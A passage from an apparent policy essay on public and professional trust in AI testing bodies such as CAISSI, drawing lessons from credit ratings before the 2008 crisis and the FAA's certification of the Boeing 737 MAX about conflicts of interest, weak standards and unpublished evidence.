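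A review of her book, *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), finds the analysis convincing but objects to dividing countries into just two groups, which puts Croatia with China among the closed societies. The reviewer also thinks it unfair to call people "credulous" for trusting a government when they have no independent information about it. Some of these people may also be afraid to tell an interviewer what they think.

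If Norris is right about why trust matches performance, trust in AI testing may not match its performance, even in free countries. Journalists can write what they like about CAISSI, but they can't see assessments it doesn't publish, so trust in it may depend on party, reputation or guesswork. This extrapolates from whole governments to a small office, but two older cases show what can happen when people trust an approval they can't check.

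### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit-rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, rated thousands of securities built from American home loans. Banks bundled the loans and sold claims on the repayments. Some investors had first claim on the money, so they would lose only if a very large number of borrowers defaulted. The agencies gave many of these safer claims their top rating, triple-A.

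The ratings depended heavily on how likely borrowers were to default together. For example, a security might lose money only if loans in both Florida and Nevada go bad, with a 10% chance of that happening in each state. The chance of a loss is 1% if the two risks are unrelated, but 10% if both come from the same national fall in house prices. House prices did fall nationally, and the official inquiry into the crisis later reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

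The people who relied on these ratings were mostly professionals at banks, insurers and pension funds. They had some good reasons, since the agencies had a long record of rating company debt, and checking thousands of mortgages was slow and expensive. Regulators also gave investors reasons to use the ratings whether or not they believed them. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and some funds could buy only those securities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had used ratings in its rules since 1975.

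But rating a company differs from rating a bundle of mortgages, so the agencies' record was less relevant than it looked. The agencies also had a conflict of interest, because issuers paid for the ratings of their own securities. The trade publication CFO reported that the SEC's examiners had found problems with this arrangement. An issuer could take its next deal to a more generous agency, much as a Gujarat factory could choose a more lenient auditor.

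An earlier inspection would probably have exposed the weakness sooner. Congress had only recently made the rating agencies a regulated industry, according to the SEC's *Clear and Consistent Rules*. In July 2008 the SEC (2008) announced that its ten-month examinations of all three had found that they had struggled with the growing number and complexity of mortgage deals since 2002, and hadn't properly documented how they rated them. They also seemed to monitor old ratings less thoroughly than they made new ones. Borrowers were already missing more payments in 2006, so better monitoring might have revealed the mistake before investors bought many of the worst securities.

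The SEC's examiners had the benefit of hindsight, since the market was already in trouble. But a few fund managers had studied the underlying loans before the crisis and made fortunes by betting against them, so outsiders with enough skill and a strong motive could find the weakness. Publishing the loan data in a convenient form would have let more outsiders look for it.

AI certification could repeat some of this history. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that developers' internal checks can't reliably show outsiders which systems deserve trust, and proposes certification that would make trustworthiness comparable and "commercially meaningful". Credit ratings also had both qualities. The paper calls for independent certifiers who look at a system's actual results, which is sensible if they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. Lawmakers should also be careful about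 what a certificate entitles a developer to. After the crisis, Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. A law that protected developers from lawsuits once they had passed an audit would encourage the same automatic reliance.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a sensor gave false readings in both cases, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

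The FAA had authorised Boeing employees, who knew the aircraft well, to do many of its safety checks. It could never have employed enough engineers to check everything itself, and flying had become much safer under this system. Airlines, pilots and passengers relied on the FAA's certificate, and foreign regulators usually accepted its approval of American aircraft after limited checks of their own. The MAX also looked like a modest update of a plane that had been flying since the 1960s.

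The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that Boeing had captured. Conflicts of interest in the delegation system were among the main problems, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Other problems included Lion Air's poor safety record and a mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair, which investigators rejected because they showed a different plane. But poor maintenance at Lion Air can't explain why the same software also forced down another airline's plane.

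Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The House committee that investigated the crashes answered that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. Auditors under the White House accord could face the same problem. If developers write weak standards, an honest auditor may correctly report that a dangerous system meets them.

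Several people had information that could have exposed the weakness. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken about ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, about four in ten respondents said they saw potential undue pressure. An FAA engineer who learned of both might have asked harder questions about MCAS and about who was checking it.

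The FAA's best opportunity to warn the public came after the first crash of the Boeing 737 MAX, when it estimated that without a fix, the plane could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate only after the second crash. If the FAA had published the estimate at once, airlines and foreign regulators could have decided for themselves whether the plane should keep flying before the fix was ready.

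### Whose trust matters

Most of the people who bought mortgage securities or approved the Boeing 737 MAX abroad were professionals who could have checked more than they did, rather than members of the general public. Their trust mattered most because they decided where the money went and which planes could fly. For AI, the people in that position include ministers, insurers, hospital managers and other testers.

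A tester should therefore worry more about convincing these people than about its national poll rating, and should give them enough evidence to catch its mistakes. The public still needs to know when these people disagree, because voters can demand an explanation and users can wait before relying on a system. A reassuring finding may be wrong even if everyone in the field accepts it, particularly if they all relied on the same test.

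Foreign regulators relied less on the FAA after the second MAX crash. China grounded the plane the next day, two days before the FAA did. European regulators did their own review and let the plane return about two months after the FAA did. UK AISI or the EU's AI Office could similarly repeat some of CAISSI's tests before accepting its conclusions, but they would need access to the same models, which the British testers briefly lacked in September 2026.
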